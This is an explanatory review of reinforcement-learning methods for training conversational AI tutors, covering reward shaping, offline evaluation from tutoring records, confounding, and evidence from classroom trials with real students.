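This passes credit backwards one turn at a time. Suppose students usually succeed once they have written an equation, so the best action in that state has a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the value Nam and colleagues used, a question that gets the student to write one is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though it earned no immediate reward. If instructing the student leads to a state worth 0.5, instructing is worth 0.45. Their final policy uses conservative Q-learning, a version that lowers the estimated value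 of actions the data rarely contain.

The researchers also looked for moments when another action had a higher value than the usual one. They had Claude take that action and finish the conversation, which added 2,500 conversations. The share of successful conversations in the data rose from 74.6% to 82.8%, so about 93% of the new ones must have succeeded. Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that the values were already useful. However, for the new conversations they instructed Claude to continue until the student solved the problem and gave it a list of correct forms of a key expression, which probably explains some of the rise.

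In 300 test conversations per tutor with a simulated student, the policies trained by conservative Q-learning achieved substantially higher success rates than Claude with written instructions alone. The advantage disappeared on seven new problems, where both averaged about 27%. A policy that imitated the actions in the 2,500 added conversations averaged 36%, and it relied much more on instructing in two problems where it did especially well.

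That last result suggests a problem with the reward, which counts success during the conversation and includes no test afterwards. Because of the discount, solving the problem is worth 0.73 on turn 3 but only 0.43 on turn 8, so the reward favors whatever gets the answer fastest. The four actions are also broad. "What does the $60 stand for?" and "What is $50 divided by 2?" both count as questions, so the policy can't learn to prefer one to the other.

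### Testing the student after every turn

The chess tutor trained on *StudentSim* avoids the credit problem because each piece of advice gets its own reward. A tutor with many turns could do something similar if the simulated student took the test after every reply, and not only at the end. Call the solve rate at each point Φ. Here it is for conversation A, starting from 0.25:

| Tutor's message | Φ after the student's reply | Change |
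| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks how the student got 4/3 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Says to do the same to top and bottom | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Asks whether 4/3 can be right | 0.500 | +0.375 |
| Asks what size of piece fits both | 0.875 | +0.375 |

The bad advice now has its own negative number. The changes add up to 0.625, the final solve rate minus the starting one, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum).

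Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can add rewards of this form without changing which policy is best. The extra reward for each step is

γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

and Φ counts as 0 once the conversation is over. In the example, with γ = 1, the end of the conversation therefore brings an extra −0.875, which cancels the final reward of 0.875. The tutor has already received that reward in instalments. Its total is 0.625 instead of 0.875, and the difference of 0.25 is the starting solve rate, which is the same for every conversation about the problem. Any leakage penalty stays as it was. The proof works for any Φ, even a bad one, though a bad Φ can make learning slower.

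Rewarding the solve rate itself after each turn, instead of its change, would favor longer conversations over more learning. In conversation A, the four values add up to 1.75. Another tutor could raise the solve rate to 0.5 with its first message and then make small talk for ten turns. It would receive 0.5 each turn for a total of 5.5, about three times as much, even though it taught less. Rewarding the changes gives the tutor in conversation A 0.625 and the other tutor 0.25. Rewarding the student's next correct answer has the same flaw, since a tutor can get more reward by asking more easy questions.

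The main drawback is the number of student attempts required. Eduardo's student makes 16 per conversation. Testing it after each of 11 tutor messages would take 176, which adds about 4 million attempts over a typical run of 25,600 full-length conversations. The measurements would still be rough. Near a solve rate of 0.5, the difference between two rates from 16 attempts each has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is probably larger than the effect of most single messages. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 200 attempts after every turn. The errors don't accumulate, because if Φ is too high after one turn, that turn gets too much credit and the next gets too little by the same amount.

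More precise credit also makes a bad test easier to exploit. On TutorRL's test, a tutor that states the answer might raise Φ from 0.25 to 0.9 in one step. Training would then credit the whole gain to the message that gave away the answer, whereas it now spreads the gain over the conversation. Turn-level credit is safer with Eduardo's test, which hides the tutor's words and uses a new problem.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures progress for models that search documents over many steps, using less computation because it needs no sampled attempts. After each step, a frozen model reads everything found so far, and the researchers calculate the probability it gives to the correct answer. The credit for a step depends on what fraction of the remaining gap to the answer it closes, so halving a small gap earns as much as halving a large one. The method might work less well for a maths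 student, because the probability of writing "14" straight away is a poor measure of whether the student could reach 14 by working through the problem.

Another method is to replay a conversation from each turn with several different messages and compare the results. Wei and colleagues tried this on a two-turn task in which a model searched Wikipedia and then answered a question. With separate credit for each turn, the model's answer exactly matched the correct one 50% of the time, compared with 33% when the same rewards were merged into one number. But the method branches at every turn, so with 16 options at each of Eduardo's 11 tutor turns, it would need 16¹⁰ conversations per problem, or about a trillion.

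### Turn credit in emotional conversations

Some of the most relevant recent methods come from training models to comfort or calm people. As in tutoring, the benefit of a good reply may not appear until several turns later.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use a simulated person who has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. The simulator updates both after every reply, which provides a turn reward at no extra cost. The advantage for a turn is

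conversation's advantage + α × (turn's reward − average turn reward in that conversation)

where α sets the weight of the turn rewards. Subtracting the average matters because the corrections then add up to zero within a conversation. They move credit between turns but don't make the conversation as a whole look better or worse. In conversation A, the average change is 0.156. With α = 8, the four messages would get advantages of +0.35, −0.65, +3.35 and +3.35 instead of +1.60 each. Training would now discourage the bad advice, although the conversation ended well.

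On their test, a score of 0 means the person ended up feeling as they had at the start, and 100 is a realistic good outcome. An 8-billion-parameter model scored −22.4 before training and +22.4 after it. Training without turn rewards raised the score only to −4.9, and training with turn rewards but without subtracting the average raised it to +10.0. The fully trained model still scored +16.6 when a different language model played the person, so its improvement wasn't limited to one simulator.

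Looking at each change separately gives the opening question in conversation A little credit, although the tutor may have needed the answer to choose its later questions. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by combining two measures. The first compares the immediate change at a turn with the changes at all the other turns in the group. The second adds up all changes from that turn onwards, discounting later ones slightly, and compares the total with those for the same turn in the other conversations. A question that leads to progress three turns later can score well on the second measure.

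Their simulated user needs three kinds of empathy, and a judge model estimates after each reply how much of each need remains. The reward for a reply is how much closer it brings the user to having all three needs met. Rewarding this change worked better than rewarding the distance itself, as the small-talk example would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, MICA, with a version of GRPO that added up the same turn rewards into one number per conversation. A 7B model scored 15.7 on a test of emotional support before training, 28.2 after GRPO and 58.2 after MICA. For a 32B model, the scores were 68.9, 73.6 and 84.2. These are averages over three training runs, and both methods had the same information about each turn, so the results are good evidence that assigning credit by turn can help a lot. However, the training environment was adapted from the same test. On a separate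 test of emotional intelligence, the 7B model scored 54.6 after GRPO and 55.8 after MICA.

The researchers did not test MICA, TRACE or the *EIBench* method on tutoring. The results may not carry over, because in both emotional settings a language model sets the turn reward by estimating how someone feels. A simulated student that rated its own understanding after each message would be easy to exploit, since it might claim to understand after any confident explanation. Testing the student is harder to exploit but takes more computation and gives noisier results.

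Tutoring has some turn-level methods of its own. *UCO* rewards each message according to the student's next reply and the level of hint. Adak and colleagues describe work by Shi and colleagues that uses simulated continuations of the conversation to estimate what a message contributes. They conclude that frequent rewards are easier to learn from but easier to game, while delayed results are closer to real learning but noisy.

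### Rewards that arrive weeks later

None of these methods can yet train a conversational tutor on what a student remembers next month. If each of 100 updates had to wait four weeks for test results, the delay alone would make a run take more than seven years. Running many conversations at once wouldn't shorten this, because each update needs conversations from a recent version of the tutor. After several updates, the probabilities of many tokens could have moved past DPPO's limit, and the algorithm would have to discard part of the delayed data.

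The results would also be hard to attribute to particular tutor messages. A student who has three conversations a week, with ten tutor messages each, will have read 120 messages by a test four weeks later, and will also have had lessons, done homework and talked to friends. GRPO deals with such outside influences by repeating the same situation several times, which is impossible with a real student.

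Turn rewards based on Φ don't remove the need to wait for the real reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell's result assumes will eventually arrive. Without it, the turn rewards add up to the same total whatever the tutor does, so they can't favor good teaching over bad. A developer could instead use a prediction of next month's test score as the reward, but the tutor would then learn to raise the prediction, even where it is wrong.

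So far, long-term results have been more useful for evaluating a teaching program than for training one. Adak and colleagues cite a five-month trial in high schools of a program that worked alongside an AI tutor, using reinforcement learning to choose practice problems. Its students did better on an unaided final exam than students who got the problems in a fixed order. The program adjusted the difficulty using signals from the practice sessions, and the exam came only at the end. A usable prediction of long-term learning would need records that link many tutoring conversations to later tests.

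## Learning from records of real tutoring

Online tutoring services store large numbers of lessons, and some also have the students' later test results. Offline reinforcement learning uses such records to train a policy without holding any new conversations. The students are real, so they forget, lose patience and make the mistakes that children make, and no student has to be taught by a tutor that is still learning by trial and error. But a record contains only what the tutor chose to do, so if Ben's tutor asked him a question, nobody knows how he would have done with a worked example.

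### When helpful hints look harmful

Suppose a tutor teaches 100 weak students and 100 strong ones, and gives hints mostly to the weak:

| Students | Passed with a hint | Passed without a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Strong | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Hints help both groups, yet students who get hints pass far less often, because most of them were weak to begin with. The student's ability affects both the tutor's choice and the result, which statisticians call confounding. A program that learned from the bottom row would stop giving hints, and the overall pass rate would fall from 57% to 52.5%. Giving everyone a hint would raise it to 60%.

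The correction is easy if the records identify the weak students. But a human tutor may have given a hint because a child sounded unsure, and the transcript may not show it. The safest remedy is to let the tutor choose at random among acceptable options during data collection. Weak and strong students then get hints equally often, apart from chance, and a simple comparison gives the correct figures, 60% against 52.5%.

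### Counting some records more than others

Importance weighting estimates how students would do with a new policy by giving more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

weight = chance of the recorded actions under the new policy / chance under the old policy

estimate = average of (weight × result) over all records

An evaluation of a tutor that gives everyone a hint counts each weak student who got a hint 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, each strong student who got one 1/0.2 = 5 times, and students without hints zero times. The estimate is (24 × 1.25 + 18 × 5) / 200 = 0.60, which is correct. The method requires the probability of each choice the old tutor made, which software can log but a human tutor can't report.

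The weight for a whole conversation is the product of the ratios at every turn. Suppose the old tutor was equally likely to give a hint or ask a question at each of ten turns, and the new one always asks a question. The new policy is twice as likely as the old one to ask each question, so a conversation of ten questions gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only about ten in 10,000 recorded conversations will consist of ten questions, and all the others get a weight of zero. The estimate is still right on average, but in practice it depends on how those ten or so students did.

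For a language model that writes its own messages, the weights are even more extreme. A typical Eduardo conversation has about 1,600 tutor tokens. If a new model were 1% more likely to write each token, the conversation's weight would be about 8 million.

### Six choices in a fractions game

In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used importance weighting on a task with few decisions. In the game Refraction, players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. Six times per player, the program chose which concept to introduce next, such as halves or ninths. It chose at random for about six weeks on an educational website, and the researchers collected records of 11,300 players.

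The reward was one point for every concept completed after the first, and the last concept counted only if the player also completed a test level. Players could quit at any time, so the researchers couldn't give everyone a final exam. They argue that completing levels requires some mastery but acknowledge that players can get through most levels by trial and error. The reward therefore measures something closer to engagement than to learning.

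Even six choices allow 560 different orders, which leaves about 20 players for each. To use more of the data, the researchers weighted each point only by the choices made before it, so a player whose first three concepts matched the new policy still counted for those three. They also trained and tested each policy on players from different periods, because children who play on a school holiday may differ from those who play in class.

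They then tried four policies on 2,000 new players. The adaptive policy with the best estimate earned 32% more reward than either random order or the game designers' planned order. This was 0.38 more concepts per player, or about one extra level. The best fixed order was not significantly better than random, so adapting to the player seems to have mattered. The adaptive policy mostly chose between two orders, apparently giving players who did well in the introduction a maths concept first and the others a spatial one. All four results fell within the margins of error they had calculated from the old records.

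They found that a model of the player with 15 or 20 hidden states predicted unseen data better than one with 10, but led to worse policies. The extra detail described behaviour that didn't matter for choosing the next concept. The same applies to simulated students. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, which used public records of tens of thousands of students, also reports that a bigger description of the student may not be better.

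### A physics tutor with 260 decisions

Cordillera, a tutor for college physics, made about 260 decisions per student on whether to ask for the next step or tell it, far too many for importance weighting. Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010), in *The More the Merrier?*, instead used records to build a model of how lessons progress. For each kind of situation, they counted how often asking or telling led to each next situation, then calculated which choices should produce the most learning by the end. This method combines pieces of different students' lessons, but it treats two moments as identical if they match on a few recorded features. The policy for kinetic energy, for example, used only the difficulty of the step, how wordy the tutor had been and how many physics terms the tutor had used per word.

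In *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?*, Chi, Jordan and VanLehn (2014) describe a first attempt that failed. Sixty-four students worked with a version of the tutor that made its choices at random, and the policy trained on their records did no better than random choices with 37 new students. For the second attempt, the researchers used the records from both groups, considered 50 features instead of 18, and trained a separate policy for each of eight physics topics.

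The reward this time was the real student's learning gain from pretest to post-test, divided by the room for improvement. The researchers also trained an opposite set of policies to minimize this gain. They randomly assigned students to one set or the other, and 57 finished. Students taught with the policies trained to maximize the gain scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on the post-test, after adjustment for pretest scores, and did significantly better on seven of the eight topics.

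Both groups spent about four and a half hours with the tutor, and in both it asked rather than told roughly 76% of the time. The benefit therefore came from when the tutor asked rather than how often, so a general instruction to ask more questions would not capture it.

The comparison exaggerates the value of the training because one group had a tutor designed to teach badly. That group still learned a significant amount, and *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* (2011) attributes such learning to the content and the practice. The 2014 paper reports that the successful policies also produced more learning than random choice, but those groups took part in different years. Their pretest scores were similar, so this is reasonable evidence of a benefit, though weaker than a randomised comparison.

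Later classroom results were less impressive. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, 2018) reports four experiments in which policies trained on records chose between giving students worked examples and giving them problems. The choice of policy affected exam scores only for some students. For those students, policies trained on immediate rewards did better than policies trained on a single delayed reward, which is consistent with the difficulty of assigning credit over a long lesson. Shen also notes that most earlier policies of this type had not beaten random choice. The 2019 review, which covered a wider range of methods, reported a more favorable count.

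### Staying close to what tutors have tried

Q-learning, the method behind Nam and colleagues' tutor, can overvalue actions that don't appear in fixed records. Suppose tutors in the records responded to a certain mistake with a hint 60% of the time and a question 40% of the time, but never drew a diagram. The model values the hint at 0.5, the question at 0.6 and the diagram at 0.9. The 0.9 is only a guess, but ordinary Q-learning would choose the diagram and use that value to update the values of earlier turns. If the tutor kept interacting with students, it would try the diagram and the results would correct the estimate, but training only on the records provides no such correction.

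Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the training objective:

α × (log of the sum of e^*Q* over all actions − *Q* of the recorded action)

Here α sets how cautious the method is. In the example, the penalty pushes the diagram's value down with a strength of 0.41α and pushes the values of the hint and the question up with strengths of 0.32α and 0.09α. The records contain no successful diagrams that would raise the diagram's value, so it keeps falling until the tutor prefers something that others have tried.

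Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, avoids evaluating untried actions by estimating how good a state is if the tutor picks one of the better recorded actions. Suppose half the recorded actions were worth 0.3 and half 0.7. Their average is 0.5, but if IQL penalises a guess that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high, its estimate is 0.66. It then trains the tutor to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values.

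Because of this caution, neither method is likely to find a good approach that nobody in the records used. If diagrams were worth 0.9, a cautious tutor would never learn that. Caution is also hard to define for free text, since almost every sentence a tutor writes is new. Nam and colleagues could use CQL partly because their policy chose among only four kinds of message.

Plain imitation is even more cautious. When Ruan and colleagues needed a fixed policy for their second study of the chocolate-box lesson, they compared imitation with direct optimisation of an importance-weighted estimate, trying 108 combinations of settings. They chose a policy that imitated the guide from the first study, because its estimated performance was better than the original guide's in most of ten splits of the data. The second study was too small to confirm a benefit.

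### Imitating in proportion to reward

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, found a way to train language models on recorded conversations without the enormous weights. They start from the fact that a weight *u* is never smaller than 1 + log *u*. Replacing one with the other turns a weight of 1,024 into about 7.9. For rewards that are never negative, it also reduces the training objective to

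average of (reward × log-probability of everything the model wrote)

This method is ordinary imitation, except that each conversation is weighted by its reward, so one with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. It doesn't require the old tutor's probabilities, so developers could apply it to records of human tutors. Its objective is a lower limit on the expected reward, and the researchers expect that limit to fall far below the true value once the new model behaves differently from the old one. The method also gives every message in a conversation the same credit.

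It also doesn't remove confounding. In the hint example, suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail 0, so the new tutor imitates only the conversations with students who passed. If it can tell weak students from strong ones, it will give hints to 86% of the weak students, up from 80%, and 21% of the strong ones, up from 20%. Both changes are small improvements. If it can't tell them apart, it will give hints to 37% of all students, down from 50%, and students will do worse.

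The experiments used a scripted user instead of real students. For each question, the user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve the problem, think harder and give a final answer. The reward was GPT-4o's overall score for the conversation. A version that compared each reward with the average for the same question was the most accurate method in 7 of 12 experiments and among the top two in 10. That comparison needs several conversations from the same starting point, which records of real students don't provide.

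When the models wrote out their reasoning, this version solved 19% of problems from *MathDial* and the untrained model solved none. But GPT-4o rated its explanations as less helpful for learning, at 1.83 out of 10 against 2.20 for the untrained model's. The results are good evidence that the method can make a model answer more accurately, but not that it would make a model teach better.

### Choosing a teaching style for Dutch students

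Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, trained a program on live data from high-school students using a Dutch company's tutoring service. At the start of each conversation, the program uses the subject and topic to pick one of 20 sets of instructions for the language model that writes the tutor's messages. Examples are "Coach", which gives supportive step-by-step help, and "Feynman", which asks the student to explain the topic to the tutor. Because the program makes only one choice per conversation, it needs only one ratio per record when it reuses older data.

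The program trained first on simulated students and then on each day's real conversations. It used its preferred instructions 80% of the time and otherwise sampled from all 20, so that the records would include alternatives. The researchers randomly assigned 359 students to either the program or the company's usual instructions and compared the two over 656 conversations.

Few students went on to do exercises, so the reward came from a judge model that checked each conversation for 14 features. The researchers weighted each feature by how well it matched experts' ratings of 138 earlier sessions. The feature with the largest weight, 0.44, was students correcting or reflecting on their mistakes. Students showing curiosity had a weight of −0.16, perhaps because students in those sessions asked more questions when they were lost. This negative weight discourages a tutor from making students curious.

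The results show how little of a simulated improvement can survive:

| Measure | Usual instructions | Trained program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's score, simulated students | about 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Judge's score, real students | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| Went on to do exercises | 19.6% | 20.8% |

Neither difference with real students was statistically significant. When the program sampled its instructions, 28.1% of students went on to exercises, but these students had the lowest accuracy, 64.3% compared with 71.4% for the usual instructions. The accuracy differences could easily be due to chance.

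Chang and colleagues also report that the program shortened conversations of five or more turns by about three turns, but there was no significant difference across all conversations. The instructions can affect which conversations reach five turns, so the two groups may no longer be comparable among these longer conversations.

The most useful finding is that the program started the trial with a preference for Feynman from simulation, but moved to Coach after real students responded better to it. Average scores were 0.62 for Coach and 0.56 for Feynman. The program seems to have used Coach mainly towards the end of the trial, so changes in students or topics may explain part of the gap.

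### Using records to correct a simulation

Simulation and records have different weaknesses:

| | Simulated student | Ordinary records | Records with random choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism of responses | Uncertain | Real | Real |
| Untried kinds of message | Can test them | Can't test them | Can't test them |
| Differences between students | Can replay the same student | Can distort comparisons | Balance out on average |
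| Main cost | Computing | Privacy and missing tests | Some poorly chosen lessons |

Random choices do little harm when every option is reasonable. In Refraction, random order did slightly better than the designers' plan. Records that include what students later learned are harder to get, since few of the studies Adak and colleagues surveyed measured learning directly.

Even a modest set of such records could improve a simulated student, if developers use it to compare the effects of tutor messages. Suppose weak students pass 30% of the time with a hint and 20% without, while a simulated student passes 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. Hints then add 40 points in the simulation instead of 10, and a tutor trained on it would rely on them too much. The developer should adjust the simulation until hints add 10 points. Fitting it to the confounded totals, 42% with hints and 72% without, would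 produce a simulated student that does worse with hints.

Chang and colleagues made a simpler adjustment, applying a curve to the judge's scores to bring their spread in simulation closer to that in real conversations. The curve never changes which of two conversations scores higher, so it could do little about the simulation's bias toward Feynman. Correcting that bias would have required having data on how real students responded to each style before starting training.

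## Whether the gains carry over to real students

A tutor that raises a simulated student's scores may have learned to teach, or may only have learned what works on Llama. Adak and colleagues rank evidence about AI tutors on a ladder of five steps, according to the strongest claim about learners that a study supports:

1. A component or a single response works as intended.
2. The teaching is good, according to people or a judge model.
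3. The tutor affects what happens next, such as whether the student solves a task.
4. Real students learn more, as measured by a test.
5. What they learned lasts or transfers to new material.

The survey covers work up to the end of August 2026 and includes 15 studies that trained or optimised a tutor. One stops at step 1, nine at step 2, four at step 3 and one at step 4. None reaches step 5.

TutorRL is on step 3, which doesn't require a human learner, and so is the tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on predicted replies. In TutorRL, the student solving the problems was Llama. Eduardo appeared too late for the survey but belongs on the same step. Its new problem resembles the transfer tests of step 5, but the student solving it is also Llama.

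### Eduardo with other students and judges

Macina and colleagues also tested their tutors outside the training setup. They took 500 conversations from *MathDial* and 500 from Eedi, cut each one off just before a tutor message in the middle, and had their models write that message. The scoring model from MathTutorBench then compared it with what the human tutor had written. The table shows how often it preferred the model's message:

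| Model | *MathDial*, before training | *MathDial*, after | Eedi, before training | Eedi, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 30.2% | 78.0% | 38.7% | 72.4% |
| 9B | 38.0% | 82.2% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| 14B | 70.2% | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| 27B | 82.4% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% |

With 500 conversations, the 27B model's rise on *MathDial* is too large to be chance, but its drop on Eedi could easily be due to chance. Training therefore improved the best tutor's messages to GPT-3.5, which plays the student in *MathDial*, but did not measurably improve its messages to the real students on Eedi. The 4B and 9B models improved greatly on both, while the 14B model hardly changed on either.

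Beating human tutors is weak evidence that a model teaches well. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B beat them 60% of the time on MathDial and 66% on Eedi, even though it gave away the solution in 93% of its own conversations. A win means only that the scoring model rated one message above another, and no student replied to the new message.

A benchmark called TutorMoments does include replies, from Gemini 3.7 Flash playing the student in 100 scenes based on real tutoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores each tutor from 0 to 1 on scaffolding, on rigour, and on avoiding too much help. Macina and colleagues ran it once with plain instructions and once with instructions that stated the scoring criteria:

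| Tutor | Scaffolding, plain → with criteria | Rigour | Avoiding too much help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| Eduardo-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |

With plain instructions, Eduardo scores best on scaffolding and on avoiding too much help, and comes close to Claude on rigour. When the instructions state the criteria, both larger companies' models score higher than Eduardo on rigour and on avoiding too much help. Even the untrained Qwen model, given the criteria, scores higher on those two measures than Eduardo does without them. Good instructions can therefore achieve much of what the training did, although the untrained model then uses about 1,100 tokens of private reasoning per message,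 compared with about 155 for Eduardo.

These results are good evidence that Eduardo's habits hold up with a different student and a different judge. They put Eduardo on step 2 of the ladder as well as step 3, but they can't show that anyone learned more from it.

### The missing trial

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have had real students use a conversational tutor trained on a simulated student's gains and then take a test without it. Expert players rated the chess tutor trained with *StudentSim*, but nobody measured whether its advice improved anyone's chess. Ruan and colleagues did test children who had used their guide, but they had trained it on real children's gains.

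*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study on step 4, comes closest. It reports the five-month trial that Adak and colleagues cite, which took place in a Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to hold back answers until the student had made a serious effort. For a randomly chosen half of the students, a program chose the difficulty of each practice problem. The others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

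The program estimates where each student started, how fast the student learns and how far the student could get, and updates these estimates using the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot. To choose a problem, it simulates many sequences of problems on this model of the student, finds the one that leads to the best performance, and assigns the first problem in it. The researchers had set the model's parameters using data from an earlier pilot with real students.

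On a written exam without AI, the 770 students in the analysis scored 0.15 standard deviations higher with the program than with the fixed sequence. This shows that planning on a simulated learner can help real ones when data from real students shape the simulation. However, the program chose only among four levels of difficulty, and the researchers did not train the chatbot's messages this way. A tutor that can write anything would have far more ways to exploit a flawed simulation.

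### What happens when AI tutors hold back answers

Other trials tested tutors that teach much as Eduardo does but were not trained on simulated gains. The Turkish high-school experiment by Bastani and colleagues is still one of the clearest. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, with four 90-minute sessions per class. Plain GPT-4 lowered students' later exam grades. A tutor that held back answers avoided this harm, but its students did no better on the exam than those who used only books. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers who used AI overestimated their learning.

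A longer trial had similarly modest results. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year experiment by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, in which 18 middle schools added Khanmigo to daily remedial maths sessions. This raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.32 for human tutoring in a review of 36 studies. Students used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A simulated student always answers the tutor, so training with one can't prepare a tutor for students who ignore it.

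Asher and colleagues avoided this problem by starting a conversation after every answer. Their tutor's advantage over explanations barely reached statistical significance, and it was limited to harder versions of the practised problems. People who got explanations did about as well as those who got the tutor on a question about a type of fence the lesson hadn't covered, and on one that combined several ideas.

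### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a 2025 trial of Google's LearnLM on Eedi, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When they got the opening question of a topic wrong, 91 of the students received a fixed hint and the other 74 had a text conversation with a tutor. The trial randomly assigned each conversation to a human tutor or to LearnLM, and a human could edit or replace every LearnLM message before the student saw it.

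| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM outperformed students given hints by 28 percentage points on the question they had just discussed, but by only 10 points on the next topic. They outperformed students with human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two kinds of tutor may be equally good. Students also switched between LearnLM and human tutors from one session to the next, so the trial can't show what either would achieve over a term.

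LearnLM 2.0 Flash hardly raised the solve rate of Llama, the simulated student in TutorRL's test. But the LearnLM model in the British trial, also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, did at least as well as experienced teachers. The comparison is imperfect because LearnLM had a supervisor in the trial and received an explanation of each student's likely misconception. Still, it is a reason not to reject a tutor only because a simulated student gained little from it.

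The supervisors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed. The most common reason for editing, which accounted for 44% of edits, was to change the pace before students became exasperated. One tutor described a child asking "Can I go now?" when LearnLM tried to dig deeper into a correct answer.

Eduardo could well have the same problem. Its instructions tell it to keep deepening a student's understanding even if the student can already solve the problem. Training increased the 27B tutor's average from 7.1 to 9.5 messages per conversation and reduced the share of conversations it ended itself from 82% to 53%. Llama never asks to leave, so the reward didn't discourage the tutor from continuing.

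### General models as a comparison

Even if students learned a lot from a tutor like Eduardo, its special training might not be the reason. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general AI tutors, each an existing language model with brief instructions. The 2,383 participants, mostly university students, prepared for the maths or verbal part of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. They took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test with different questions.

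Students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points (about 1.7 questions out of 27) more than students who watched videos, and by 0.6 points less than students with human tutors. The 90% interval for the difference between AI and human tutors ran from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more. The researchers counted the two kinds of tutor as equivalent if this interval stayed within 4.1 points of zero, which is a quarter of a standard deviation of the gains. That margin is generous, since it is two-thirds of the benefit over videos, but the interval fell well inside it.

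The students took the test straight after the lesson, so it doesn't measure how much they retained. But their results show that a general model with short instructions can already teach adults something they can use on new questions. If a trial compared Eduardo only with books or videos, Eduardo could therefore do better even if training on Llama had added nothing.

### A trial that would settle the matter

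A suitable trial would randomly assign each student to one of three groups for a whole term:

- **Trained tutor:** a model trained on simulated gains, such as Eduardo-27B.
- **Instructed tutor:** the same model without that training, but with the best teaching instructions available.
- **No AI tutor:** the same practice problems with fixed hints and worked solutions.

Comparing the two tutors would show what the training contributes, and comparing each with the third group would show whether either tutor helps. All groups should have the same amount of time, since the conversations in Asher and colleagues' experiment took nearly twice as long as explanations. Staff should watch for harmful messages and stop a conversation if necessary, but not improve the teaching, because that would hide the tutor's weaknesses.

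Students would take an unaided test before the term, another at the end, and the main one about six weeks later. The questions would be written by people who had not seen the training problems. Some would resemble the practice problems, and others would use unfamiliar settings. Students who stopped using the tutor should still take the tests. Otherwise, a tutor that drove away struggling students could appear more effective than it was.

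The trial would have to be large, because both tutors are likely to be competent and the difference between them small. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of students is

students per group = 15.7 × (1 − *R*²) / difference²

where *R*² is the share of the variation in final scores that the first test explains, and the difference is in standard deviations. If *R*² is 0.5, the trial needs:

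| True difference | Students per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 |

A difference of 0.10 is a reasonable target, given the 0.15 that Chung and colleagues found and the smaller effects of Khanmigo. Chung and colleagues excluded about a quarter of participants from their analysis, for reasons including dropout and suspected cheating. With similar losses, the trial would need about 1,070 students per group, or 3,200 in total. If half of a 0.10 advantage faded before the delayed test, the trial would need four times as many students to detect what remained.

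Trials of nearly this size are under way or planned. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a four-group trial that keeps each student in one group for a term and uses an independent standardised test. Each group gets one of fixed help, a human tutor, an AI tutor, or an AI tutor that also has the student's history. The plan was for 1,200 students, but 1,525 started, according to Eedi's *Launched*. The teaching was due to end in June 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. The researchers calculate that the trial has a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two AI groups. Supervisors again check the AI's messages, and the main test comes at the end of the term.

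J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes an even larger trial of Eedi, planned for the 2026–27 school year with about 5,900 students in 236 classes. The trial will assign whole classes instead of individual students. Because classmates tend to have similar scores, this gives it less statistical power than assigning the same number of students individually. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, a class of 25 provides about as much information as seven unrelated students.

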